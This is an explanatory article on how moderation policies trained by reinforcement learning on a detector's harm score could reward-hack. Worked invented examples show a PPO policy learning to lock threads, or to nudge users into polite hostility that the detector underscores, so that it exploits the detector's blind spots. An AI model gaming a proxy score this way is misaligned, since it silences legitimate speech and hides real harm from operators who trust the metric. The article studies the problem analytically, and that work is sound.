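# Reward hacking in moderation policies trained by reinforcement learning

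## What an intervention policy is and how a harm score trains it

An intervention policy is a trained decision rule that chooses whether to leave a conversation alone, warn someone, hide a message or lock the thread. Social platforms and chatbot operators face too many of these decisions for people to make by hand. The rule can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In moderation, a convenient source for the reward is a risk detector, a learned classifier that takes in a message or a whole conversation and outputs a harm score, h, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). If the reward is 1 − h, the policy learns to choose actions that lower the harm score.

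A lower harm score often means less harm, but the score can also fall without harm falling. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. For moderation policies, it is still largely a prediction based on the structure of the reward. No known published study shows a deployed moderation agent trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) gaming its harm score.

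### One cycle in a heated thread

In an invented example, a thread about closing a street to cars has turned hostile on a town's discussion forum. One user has called another a liar, the other has replied with an insult, and a few bystanders are taking sides. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) reports that human moderators on Wikipedia watch for threads that look likely to derail and sometimes post a single comment to calm them. Some moderators also told the researchers that stepping in early can backfire.

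An intervention policy receives the same thread as data. The state is the information it has at a given moment, such as the recent messages and perhaps each user's past warnings. Its actions are the options available to it, including doing nothing. The policy is a function from states to probabilities over actions, usually written π(a | s). Early in training, it might assign a 40 percent probability to leaving this thread alone and 30 percent to issuing a warning, with the rest spread over harsher measures. It then samples an action from those probabilities, such as warning the two users.

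People then respond, which makes the problem hard. A warning may lead a user to apologise, log off, or get angrier. The survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) describes two risks: a facilitator may hold back too long and let a quarrel escalate, or step in needlessly and raise toxicity.

The new messages form a new state, and the detector scores it. Suppose h comes out at 0.35, where the thread left alone would have scored 0.50. The reward for the warning is then 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. This number is the proxy reward, so called because it stands in for something nobody has measured. The policy may get several turns at the same thread, and the full run from its first decision to its last is an episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total over an episode:

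$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \bigl(1 - h(s_{t+1})\bigr)\right]$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after users have responded to the action at step $t$. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the policy's usual reward in similar states, and makes the better-than-usual actions more likely. PPO limits the size of each update. The updated policy is then applied to new threads, real or simulated, and the cycle repeats.

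No step in this cycle checks whether the quarrel about the street got better. The operator's true objective is to reduce real harm without losing too much legitimate speech. That objective enters training only through the detector, which cannot measure speech that never happened.

### Four actions, two rankings

In the forum thread example, suppose the policy has four actions and an all-knowing observer could score the real harm (H) and the legitimate speech lost (L) on the same 0-to-1 scale as the harm score. Every figure in this table is invented.

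| Action | Harm score h | Real harm H | Legitimate speech lost L | Proxy reward 1 − h | True value 1 − H − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warn | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Suggest milder wording | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Lock the thread | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

Locking the thread has the highest proxy reward of the four actions but the lowest true value, below even doing nothing. Warning, the best choice here, ranks third by proxy reward. An algorithm that successfully maximises 1 − h will therefore learn to lock the thread.

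The lock and the milder wording get high scores for different reasons. The detector is correct about the locked thread, because the insults stop and real harm drops to 0.02. But the reward has no term for the residents who wanted to argue about the street and now can't, and even a perfect detector wouldn't fix that.

Suggesting milder wording is a gentler action. It resembles the proactive moderation studied in *Thread With Caution* (2022), which helps users before a discussion breaks down. In the invented thread, the users accept the suggestion and write more politely, but they still despise each other. The harm score falls from 0.50 to 0.10, while real harm falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. This time the detector is wrong, and a better one would help.

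Somebody has to choose how to weight harm against lost speech, and the true-value column weights them equally. An operator who gave lost speech less than about 0.48 times the weight of harm would be right to lock this thread. The proxy reward implicitly gives lost speech zero weight.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 users in ten runs of 100 time steps each. Moderators could do nothing, warn a user, reduce a post's visibility, remove the post or ban its author. The effects of these actions came from studies of real platforms. For example, a warning lowered a user's later harmfulness by 10 percent on average, while a removal lowered both later harmfulness and activity by 20 percent. The measure of failure was the equally weighted sum of the platform's deviations from desired levels of harm, activity and engagement.

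One of the moderators removed every post with a harmfulness above 0.7. It met the harm target, with a harm loss of zero, but its total loss was 0.645, higher than the 0.462 for no moderation. Two controllers that weighed all three goals and chose among the five actions based on the state of the platform had total losses of 0.080 and 0.061.

So, at least in simulation, a moderation rule can score perfectly on harm and still leave a platform worse off than no moderation would. The result does not fully apply to the forum thread. The removal rule was set by hand, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning would find it. Activity in the simulation includes harmful posts, so it corresponds only roughly to legitimate speech. Removal also did better than no moderation when the simulation added a temporary surge of hostility, with a cost of 1.263 against 1.324.

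### Mistakes that training steers towards

Every detector makes mistakes. If one message in fifty is sarcastic abuse, a detector that can't recognize sarcastic abuse misses those messages. The rate of misses depends on how people write. Once a policy trains on the detector's output, the rate also depends on what the policy does.

In the invented table, with locking excluded, the harm score minus real harm is 0 for doing nothing, +0.05 for a warning, and −0.35 for milder wording. If a policy picks evenly among these three actions, the detector understates harm by 0.10 on average, which an operator might well tolerate. A fully trained policy picks milder wording every time, because that action has the highest proxy reward, so the same detector understates harm by 0.35 in every thread of this kind. Training can therefore lead a policy, without any intent to deceive, to choose the action whose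 harm the detector understates most.

People who design such systems have noticed that detector errors leak into the reward, though they have not always taken them to be this kind of error. *Challenging Social Media Threats using Collective Well-being Aware Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) proposed a recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, that would slow the spread of toxic posts. The proposal concedes that toxic content mistaken for healthy content would earn a positive reward. It files this under noise, and reasons that the learned policy should not suffer much, since the system acted on the same reading of the content that it was later rewarded for. (It also warns that detector failures could have heavy effects, with backfiring as the worst case, and asks for extensive tests.)

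Errors can be treated as noise when they fall at random across actions, because they then average out over many episodes. But when one action reliably produces the error, its reward is inflated every time, and more training only strengthens the policy's preference for it. The 2021 work was a design without an experiment, so it doesn't show which case would apply on a real platform.

### Choosing an intervention and labelling a post

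An intervention policy chooses what to do now, whereas a classifier labels a post as toxic or not. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing the action was always the real goal of anti-abuse work. Their paper, *Predictive Response Optimization*, describes a system that Meta ran on Instagram and Facebook against automated scraping.

Reinforcement learning is used both to judge content and to choose interventions, so a title that mentions "reinforcement learning for moderation" doesn't show which one a paper covers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to judge whether content breaks a platform's rules. *PPO-CIS* (Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt, 2026) uses PPO, but its agent labels comments rather than choosing interventions. At each step, the agent either sends a comment to one more toxicity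 classifier or labels it toxic or nontoxic. It earns reward for matching the label in the dataset and for deciding quickly.

Such a labeller can be wrong, and it can learn to trade accuracy for speed if the speed bonus is too large. It cannot make a toxic comment look clean, because the comment and its label stay fixed whatever the agent does. An intervention policy, however, changes the conversation that the detector then scores, so the detector's errors can shape what the policy learns to do.

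Fixed labels can also depend on a detector. In the main dataset behind PPO-CIS, a language model wrote 122,951 of the 139,176 toxic examples, and Google's Perspective API, itself a toxicity detector, rated them. The labels for about 88 percent of the toxic half therefore rest on that detector's ratings.

Some programs choose interventions without being trained on a score. In the simulator COSMOS, from *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a toxicity detector checks each output against a set threshold, and any output that counts as toxic triggers a response the experimenter picked in advance. The response can be a standard text or a message that a language model writes for the offending user. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) asks language models, comment by comment, how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 5 that a facilitator should step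 in. Both setups are subject to the ordinary mistakes of their detector or model, but they have no reward that would push the choice of intervention towards those mistakes.

### How close existing systems come

No known published system combines PPO, a choice among interventions, a harm score as the reward, and real users, though several have some of these.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) describes the system with the most similar reward, a monitor called TrajSafe that steers a chatbot's answers. Half of TrajSafe's reward comes from 1 − h, but it was trained with simulated users and an algorithm adapted from GRPO, a relative of PPO.

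The closest match in algorithm and actions is a bot for the chat platform Discord, which Yashodha, Divakarla and colleagues describe in the undated manuscript *Context-Aware Real-Time Audio and Image Toxicity Moderation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The manuscript comes from a conference submission server and may not have passed review, so its figures deserve caution. Two PPO agents, one for audio and one for images, choose between allowing content, muting it, warning the user and kicking the user out. Detectors supply the agents' observations. The reward comes from a hand-written table applied to synthetic examples of known severity: +1.0 for allowing clean content, −2.5 for allowing toxic content, and −3.0 for kicking someone out over clean content. Because the reward depends on the known severity and not on the detectors' output, an agent gains nothing in training when a detector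 is fooled.

The trained audio agent followed the reward table exactly. It never warned anyone, and warning earns a lower reward than muting in every column (−2.0 against −1.5 for clean content, 0.3 against 2.0 for mild toxicity, 0.2 against 1.2 for severe). If the designers wanted warnings, they chose a reward that discouraged them. The image agent sometimes warned users, although nothing in the table encourages this. On the live server, the bot combined the learned policy with a fixed sequence of penalties (mute for the first two violations, then warn, then kick from the fifth), so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what the agents had learned.

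*Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) trains a contextual bandit to decide, before each *Call of Duty* match, whether to monitor a player's voice chat. A contextual bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each decision on its own, without planning for later steps. If the bandit monitors a player and the moderation tool ToxMod flags them, the reward is 1 minus a penalty for monitoring. If ToxMod doesn't flag them, the bandit receives only the penalty. The bandit is therefore rewarded for finding high harm scores, whereas an intervention policy is rewarded for lowering them.

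Detector errors could still shape the policy. Playing with friends from the same party was one predictor of a flag. If some of those flags were friendly trash talk that ToxMod misclassified, the bandit would learn to monitor groups of friends. This is a prediction based on the reward. The study could not have detected this effect, because its test on about 207 million logged player-match records treated ToxMod's flags as the truth.

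*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also trains a bandit, on a simulated social network whose users are language models. The bandit changes what the platform recommends and how widely it shows each user's posts, and is rewarded for progress toward a platform goal, such as more contact between opposing views or less misinformation.

The kind of reward that worries people in moderation, one based on a harm classifier's score, has been used longest in a neighbouring field, the training of text generators. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave its chatbot a reward that rose as a toxicity classifier's score fell, and credits Saleh and colleagues with using such a classifier as a reward in 2019. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) combined PPO with a toxicity classifier designed to reduce unintended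 bias in its scores for text about particular social identities, so concern about detector errors in the reward dates back to at least 2022. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019) adapted reinforcement learning to write interventions in the form of replies to hate speech, but its reward depended on reference replies from the dataset rather than a harm score.

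A text generator writes all the text that the detector scores, whereas a forum policy can only warn, nudge or block, and users write the text. Results from generators are good evidence about what a toxicity score does as a training signal. They are weaker evidence about how fast a moderation policy would find the detector's errors, because the policy affects the score only through what users write, except when it locks the thread and leaves nothing to score.

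## Where a learned harm score goes wrong

A moderation policy affects the harm score mostly by influencing what users write, so its training depends on which kinds of writing the detector misjudges. Auditors have measured many of these errors on fixed collections of text. No known published study measures how often the same errors occur after a policy has trained on the score, so any claim about that frequency is still a prediction.

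### From examples to a score

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes one detector, Qwen3Guard. It is a guard model, meaning a language model trained to judge whether prompts to a chatbot and its responses are safe. Qwen, a developer of open language models, gathered more than 1.19 million examples, many of them written by language models. It paired unsafe prompts with safe ones that had the same structure, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the detector wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

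Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Measured against labels from people, the vote reached an F1 above 0.9. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful items that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 of 0.9 is good for machine labelling, but a classifier trained on those labels still learns from some that are wrong.

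The mix of examples matters too. In early experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples made the classifier more permissive, and some borderline items flipped from unsafe to safe. (The same document later describes the effect the other way round, so it's clear that the mix matters but less clear in which direction.)

After training, the classifier gives each new text a score. An operator who needs a yes-or-no decision also picks a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. A policy trained with the reward 1 − h depends only on the score, but a reward can use the yes-or-no decision instead, as Qwen's did in one experiment.

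### Disputed labels

People often disagree about what is harmful. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. Community members judged 100 posts for each slur, including whether they would report the post as hate speech. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21. The sample was small (21 completed annotation tasks) and came from AI research networks, so it can't establish what any community thinks. But the low agreement suggests that hiring annotators from the targeted group won't resolve disputes over which posts to label harmful.

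Strict guidelines can produce agreement among annotators. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labeled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, after practice rounds that continued until alpha reached 0.7. All three annotators agreed on 93.4 percent of the tweets, but high agreement is easier to reach when so few tweets are hateful.

The share of tweets labeled hateful depends on the guidelines used to label them. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, and about 0.7 percent of its tweets are hateful on average. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) sampled tweets from the same day but applied Twitter's own policy on attacks against protected groups, and found 0.29 percent. The samples also differ, but the definition probably explains much of the gap, since political hatred made up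 as much as 66 percent of the hate in HateDay's samples, depending on the language.

Which of two guard models scores higher can depend on the benchmark. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, WildGuard-7B has an F1 of 89.4 and ShieldGemma-9B has 70.3. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reverses, with 72.1 for WildGuard and 82.1 for ShieldGemma. Qwen attributes such reversals to different safety policies. Its own guard model, Qwen3Guard, has a middle label, "controversial", which can be counted as unsafe under a strict policy or safe under a loose one. If controversial prompts count as unsafe, the 8B version scores 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's benchmark. If they count as safe, it scores 76.0 and 81.3.

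Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, go further and argue that harm depends on the reader, so they give each user a separate set of thresholds. A single harm score gives the policy one definition of harm for all users. Where a community uses words differently, the score errs in the same direction every time, and more training data from the same annotators won't average the error out.

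### Identity terms, dialect and missing context

Perspective API, the toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They suspect that many of its biases come from this lack of context combined with a reliance on surface features, such as group names and dialect markers.

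Researchers have known about this kind of error for years. Jigsaw itself published evidence in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that markers of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of white-aligned English. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests specific abilities one at a time. Perspective did better on it than the academic models but struggled with negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred and often repeat its vocabulary).

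Similar errors appear in newer commercial products. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services during 2024. All five missed a lot of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or irony rather than slurs, and over-flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. In one test, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, when only 200 were. The services may have changed since then.

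Perspective missed 20.9 percent of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a collection of longer and more explicit comments. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written implicit hate, it missed 75.4 percent of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. Part of the problem on ToxiGen was the threshold for flagging, because Perspective would still rank a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83 percent of the time.

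Changing the threshold wouldn't help a policy trained on 1 − h. If implicit abuse gets lower scores than explicit abuse, an action that moves users from open insults to insinuation raises the reward. Over-flagging can lower the reward for a good action. If a policy encouraged bystanders to stand up for someone, their counter-speech could raise the harm score. Both effects are predictions from the measured errors, and none of these audits involved a trained policy.

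### Weak languages

Detectors can be much worse in some languages than in others. The table shows F1 scores that the Qwen team measured for several guard models in English and Arabic. The prompts and responses come from different benchmarks, so the scores are best compared between the two languages.

| Guard model | English prompts | Arabic prompts | English responses | Arabic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
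| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 74.5 | 44.4 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, controversial counts as unsafe | 92.1 | 88.4 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, controversial counts as safe | 74.8 | 43.5 | 78.9 | 77.5 |

WildGuard is one of the best detectors here for English prompts and close to useless for Arabic ones. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard show that this gap isn't inevitable, though Qwen was testing its own product. The last two rows also show that the effect of the labelling policy depends on the language. Counting controversial prompts as safe lowers Qwen3Guard's score by about 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, presumably because it labels many more of the harmful Arabic prompts as controversial.

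*Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a 2021 finding that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. An average over all languages hides differences like this between languages. If a policy can redirect a quarrel to a regional group whose language the detector handles badly, the harm score will fall whether or not the quarrel calms down.

### Harm that builds over many messages

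Suppose a user of the town forum replies to every post by one neighbour for six weeks. Each reply is polite, and each mentions where the neighbour parks or what time she gets home. A detector that scores one message at a time might give each reply 0.03. The average and maximum scores are then both 0.03, because the threat comes from the pattern of replies, which the detector doesn't score.

A policy trained on these scores gets 0.97 at every step for doing nothing, and no intervention could add more than 0.03. So it has almost no incentive to learn to protect the neighbour.

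Some detectors use more context. Qwen3Guard receives the earlier dialogue along with the latest message, but it classifies only the latest prompt or response. Perspective accepted longer texts but scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that its published documentation left out. The audits described here tested single texts, so they don't measure how much slow-building harm a detector misses. The forum example follows from how such detectors take in text, not from measured failure rates.

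### Thresholds and flat scores

It's tempting to read a harm score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of harm. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, whereas real harm is much rarer. Suppose a hate detector were perfectly calibrated on an even mix, so that nine out of ten texts scoring 0.9 really were hateful. If only 0.29 percent of tweets are hateful, the odds become

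$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.0029}{0.9971} \approx 0.026,$$

or a probability of about 2.6 percent.

The rarity of hateful tweets also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Tonneau and colleagues tested the best available detector for each of eight languages, along with GPT-5.1, and found no setting with both high precision and high recall. About half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2 percent by score. In a million tweets, that would mean roughly 1,450 hateful tweets among the top 32,000, or about 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. This ranking is good enough to help human reviewers decide what to read first, as the study recommends, but a policy in training has no reviewer to correct the score.

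Many guard models also produce scores that bunch up near 0 and 1. A guard typically computes its score from the raw values it assigns to two possible next words, such as "safe" and "unsafe":

$$h = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

When the two values are far apart, h is close to 0 or 1, and further changes to them barely affect it. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets. For several of them, including WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence between 90 and 100 percent, but the guards were less accurate than this implied. Even the best-calibrated guard for prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Newer models may do better.

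Flat scores make training slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study language models trained by reinforcement learning, and focus on how much the reward varies across the outputs a model is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

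Suppose a policy is equally likely to do nothing or to warn, and a warning greatly reduces the harm in a vicious thread. If the warning lowers h from 0.997 to 0.991, the reward variance is 0.000009. If it lowers h from 0.90 to 0.60, the variance is 0.0225. The minimum training time is about 14 times longer in the first case than in the second, provided the theorem applies to single moderation decisions and all the threads are like this one.

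Developers often rescale rewards, which amplifies small differences in score whether or not they reflect severity. A difference of 0.006 between two vicious threads, for example, may reflect wording more than severity.

### A detector that changes

A detector can also change after people start relying on it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public log of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues found in 2023 that rescoring an established set of prompts with a newer version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. If a policy is trained on such a service, its proxy reward can change suddenly even when the conversations stay the same.

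Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests in February and won't help users migrate. An operator who uses Perspective as a reward will have to switch to another detector, which will have its own errors, and then check the policy again. The new detector may also share some of Perspective's errors if the two were trained on related data.

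### Why test accuracy doesn't carry over to training

An unchanged detector's error rate varies with the texts it receives. *HateDay* evaluated detectors by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on representative tweets. Part of the drop occurs because precision falls when hateful texts are rarer, even if the detector handles each kind of text the same way. The tweets were also harder to classify because they contained a lot of offensive language that looked like hate.

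How well a model detects harm can also depend on who wrote the text. Liu and colleagues had the guard model Llama-Guard judge responses from ten chatbots, and its F1 ranged from 44.4 to 74.6 depending on the chatbot. A developer who tested the guard on one chatbot's responses could badly misjudge how well it would do on another's.

In these two studies, the difference in texts had nothing to do with the detector's score. Reinforcement learning makes the texts depend on the score. Let $p_\pi(k)$ be the share of conversations of kind $k$ under policy $\pi$, and let $e_k$ be the detector's error rate on that kind. The overall error rate is

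$$E(\pi) = \sum_k p_\pi(k)\, e_k.$$

A test set estimates the detector's accuracy on conversations that existed before training. Training then increases the share of conversations with low harm scores. Some of these are harmless, but others fall in a blind spot, meaning a kind of harmful content or conduct that the detector scores as harmless.

Suppose that a blind spot covers 1 percent of conversations before training and that the detector misjudges 4 percent of the rest. Its total error rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or about 5 percent, so it scores about 95 percent accuracy on a test. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of a blind-spot conversation by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the blind spot grows to cover more than half of all conversations in the twelfth round. When it covers exactly half, the error rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.04, or 52 percent, so accuracy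 has fallen from 95 to 48 percent even though the detector has not changed.

These numbers are invented, and the growth rate is an assumption. How much a real moderation policy could exploit the blind spot depends on whether any of its actions move conversations into it, as suggesting milder wording does in the forum thread. If none do, the share of conversations in the blind spot might stay near 1 percent however long training continues.

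A more accurate detector is still better, other things being equal, because it leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. But the same number of errors lowers average accuracy by about the same amount whether they are scattered or concentrated in a rare, severe blind spot, and only scattered errors tend to cancel out in training.

The accuracy of a reward model, the trained scorer that supplies the reward, can also mislead. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. They warn that accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one if it gives nearly the same score to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. In their experiments with models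 of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores for different outputs were further apart.

A detector's accuracy on last year's conversations is weak evidence that the detector is safe to train a policy on. Operators would learn more from its errors on the conversations that each available action tends to produce, including actions the current policy rarely takes. A test set drawn from past conversations contains few that followed those rare actions.

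## How PPO turns detector errors into behaviour

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where the reward came from the simulation or the game. In moderation, the reward would come from a detector that makes mistakes. Explanations of how those mistakes turn into behaviour rest mostly on deduction from how PPO works, plus a few measurements from other kinds of system.

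### One round of training

Each round starts with the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, handling a batch of threads. The program records each state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ the policy took, and the state $s_{t+1}$ that followed. The detector scores each new state, which gives the reward $R_t = 1 - h(s_{t+1})$.

A reward of 0.65 is high for a vicious thread but low for a thread about cake recipes. PPO therefore trains a second model, the value estimate $V(s)$, to predict the total reward the policy will collect from state $s$ onwards. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the rewards the policy actually receives.

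The advantage of an action, $A$, measures how much better things went than $V$ predicted. Over one step, the difference is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. PPO usually adds the differences from later steps, with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

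The number $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, helps to set how fast the weights shrink.

Next comes the update. Let $r = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO adjusts the policy to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the recorded decisions, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, often 0.2. The clip function leaves $r$ unchanged between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Without the clip, the objective would be the average of $rA$, which rises when actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative advantages become less likely. With the clip and $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective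 once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and one with a negative advantage adds nothing more once it falls below 0.8 times. If an update accidentally makes an action with a positive advantage much less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so making that action more likely again still raises the objective.

PPO makes several passes over the batch, refits $V$, and starts again with the new policy in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}$. (Many implementations also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, its starting point before reinforcement learning.)

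Schulman and colleagues scaled the results on seven simulated robotics tasks so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO with a clipping parameter of $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same method with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping therefore made PPO better at maximising the reward it was given, which helps only if that reward is right.

### How the value estimate spreads an error

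In a moderation policy, the value function $V$ learns to predict sums of $1-h$, where $h$ is the detector's harm score. It has no other information about harm, so an accurate $V$ reproduces the detector's consistent errors.

Suppose the policy makes three decisions in the forum thread about the street closure, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, so that only $\delta_t$ counts. Left alone, the thread earns 0.50 per step, and $V$ starts at 1.50. The policy suggests milder wording, and the users become politely hostile and stay that way. The detector gives 0.90 for this step, and $V$ has learned to expect 0.90 for each of the other two. The advantage is

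$$0.90 + 1.80 - 1.50 = 1.20.$$

The real harm in the polite thread is 0.45, so an accurate detector would have produced a credit of 0.55 + 1.10 − 1.50 = 0.15. The other 1.05, seven-eighths of the actual credit, comes from counting one detector error of 0.35 three times.

An action can also gain credit from later detector errors, even when the detector scored the action's own step correctly. If warnings often lead to polite hostility that the detector misses two messages later, $V$ rises for threads that have just had a warning, and so does the advantage of warning. This is an inference from Schulman and colleagues' definitions, as they don't discuss faulty rewards. No known study has measured the effect in a moderation policy.

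Some detector errors cancel out. If the detector scored every version of a thread 0.10 too low, $V$ would learn the inflated reward, and subtracting $V$ would remove the error.

### The forum thread, update by update

For a single decision, the arithmetic is easy to follow through many updates. Suppose the reference policy does nothing in 70 percent of threads like the one about the street, warns in 28 percent, and takes each of the other two actions in 1 percent. With the four proxy rewards given earlier, its average reward is

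$$0.70(0.50) + 0.28(0.65) + 0.01(0.90) + 0.01(0.98) \approx 0.551.$$

Subtracting this average from each reward gives the advantages.

| Action | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.051 |
| Warn | 0.28 | 0.65 | +0.099 |
| Suggest milder wording | 0.01 | 0.90 | +0.349 |
| Lock the thread | 0.01 | 0.98 | +0.429 |

The two rarest actions have the largest advantages, but PPO can only learn from actions the policy has tried. A batch of 256 threads usually contains two or three locks, and it contains none with probability $0.99^{256}$, or about 0.08.

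With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip is meant to keep the probability of locking from rising above 0.012 in one update if it starts at 0.01. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system for language models, uses the same numbers to argue that the clip holds back rare choices. For a choice that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the clip doesn't limit its rise in practice.

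Still, growth of 20 percent per update compounds, so the probability of locking rises from 0.01 to more than one half after 22 updates. To follow the other actions too, suppose that each update raises the probability of every action with a positive advantage by 20 percent. The added probability is taken from the lowest-scoring action still in use, for as long as there is any to take. The true values are those given earlier for the forum example.

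| Updates | Do nothing | Warn | Milder wording | Lock | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

For six updates, training appears to work, because warnings replace inaction and warning is actually the best of the four actions. Then the policy's average reward passes 0.65, the reward for a warning, and the advantage of warning turns negative even though warnings work as well as before. The same happens to milder wording once the average passes 0.90. Locking is the only action whose reward never falls below the average, so the policy ends up choosing it every time.

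If the operator removes locking from the menu, the same process ends with the policy choosing milder wording, which fools the detector. Real training would be less tidy, because users respond unpredictably and a neural network's probabilities don't change by exactly 20 percent.

### What the clip limits

Changing $\epsilon$ changes how quickly the policy shifts towards locking. At 10 percent growth per update, the probability of locking would take 42 updates to pass one half, and at 27 percent it would take 17. The clip doesn't change the sign of any advantage, so in this example the policy ends up with the same behaviour at each setting.

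*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a run with a different failure, in which the policy's choices were narrowing too far. Raising the upper limit of the clip let the probability of rare choices increase further, which delayed the collapse but wasn't enough on its own to prevent it.

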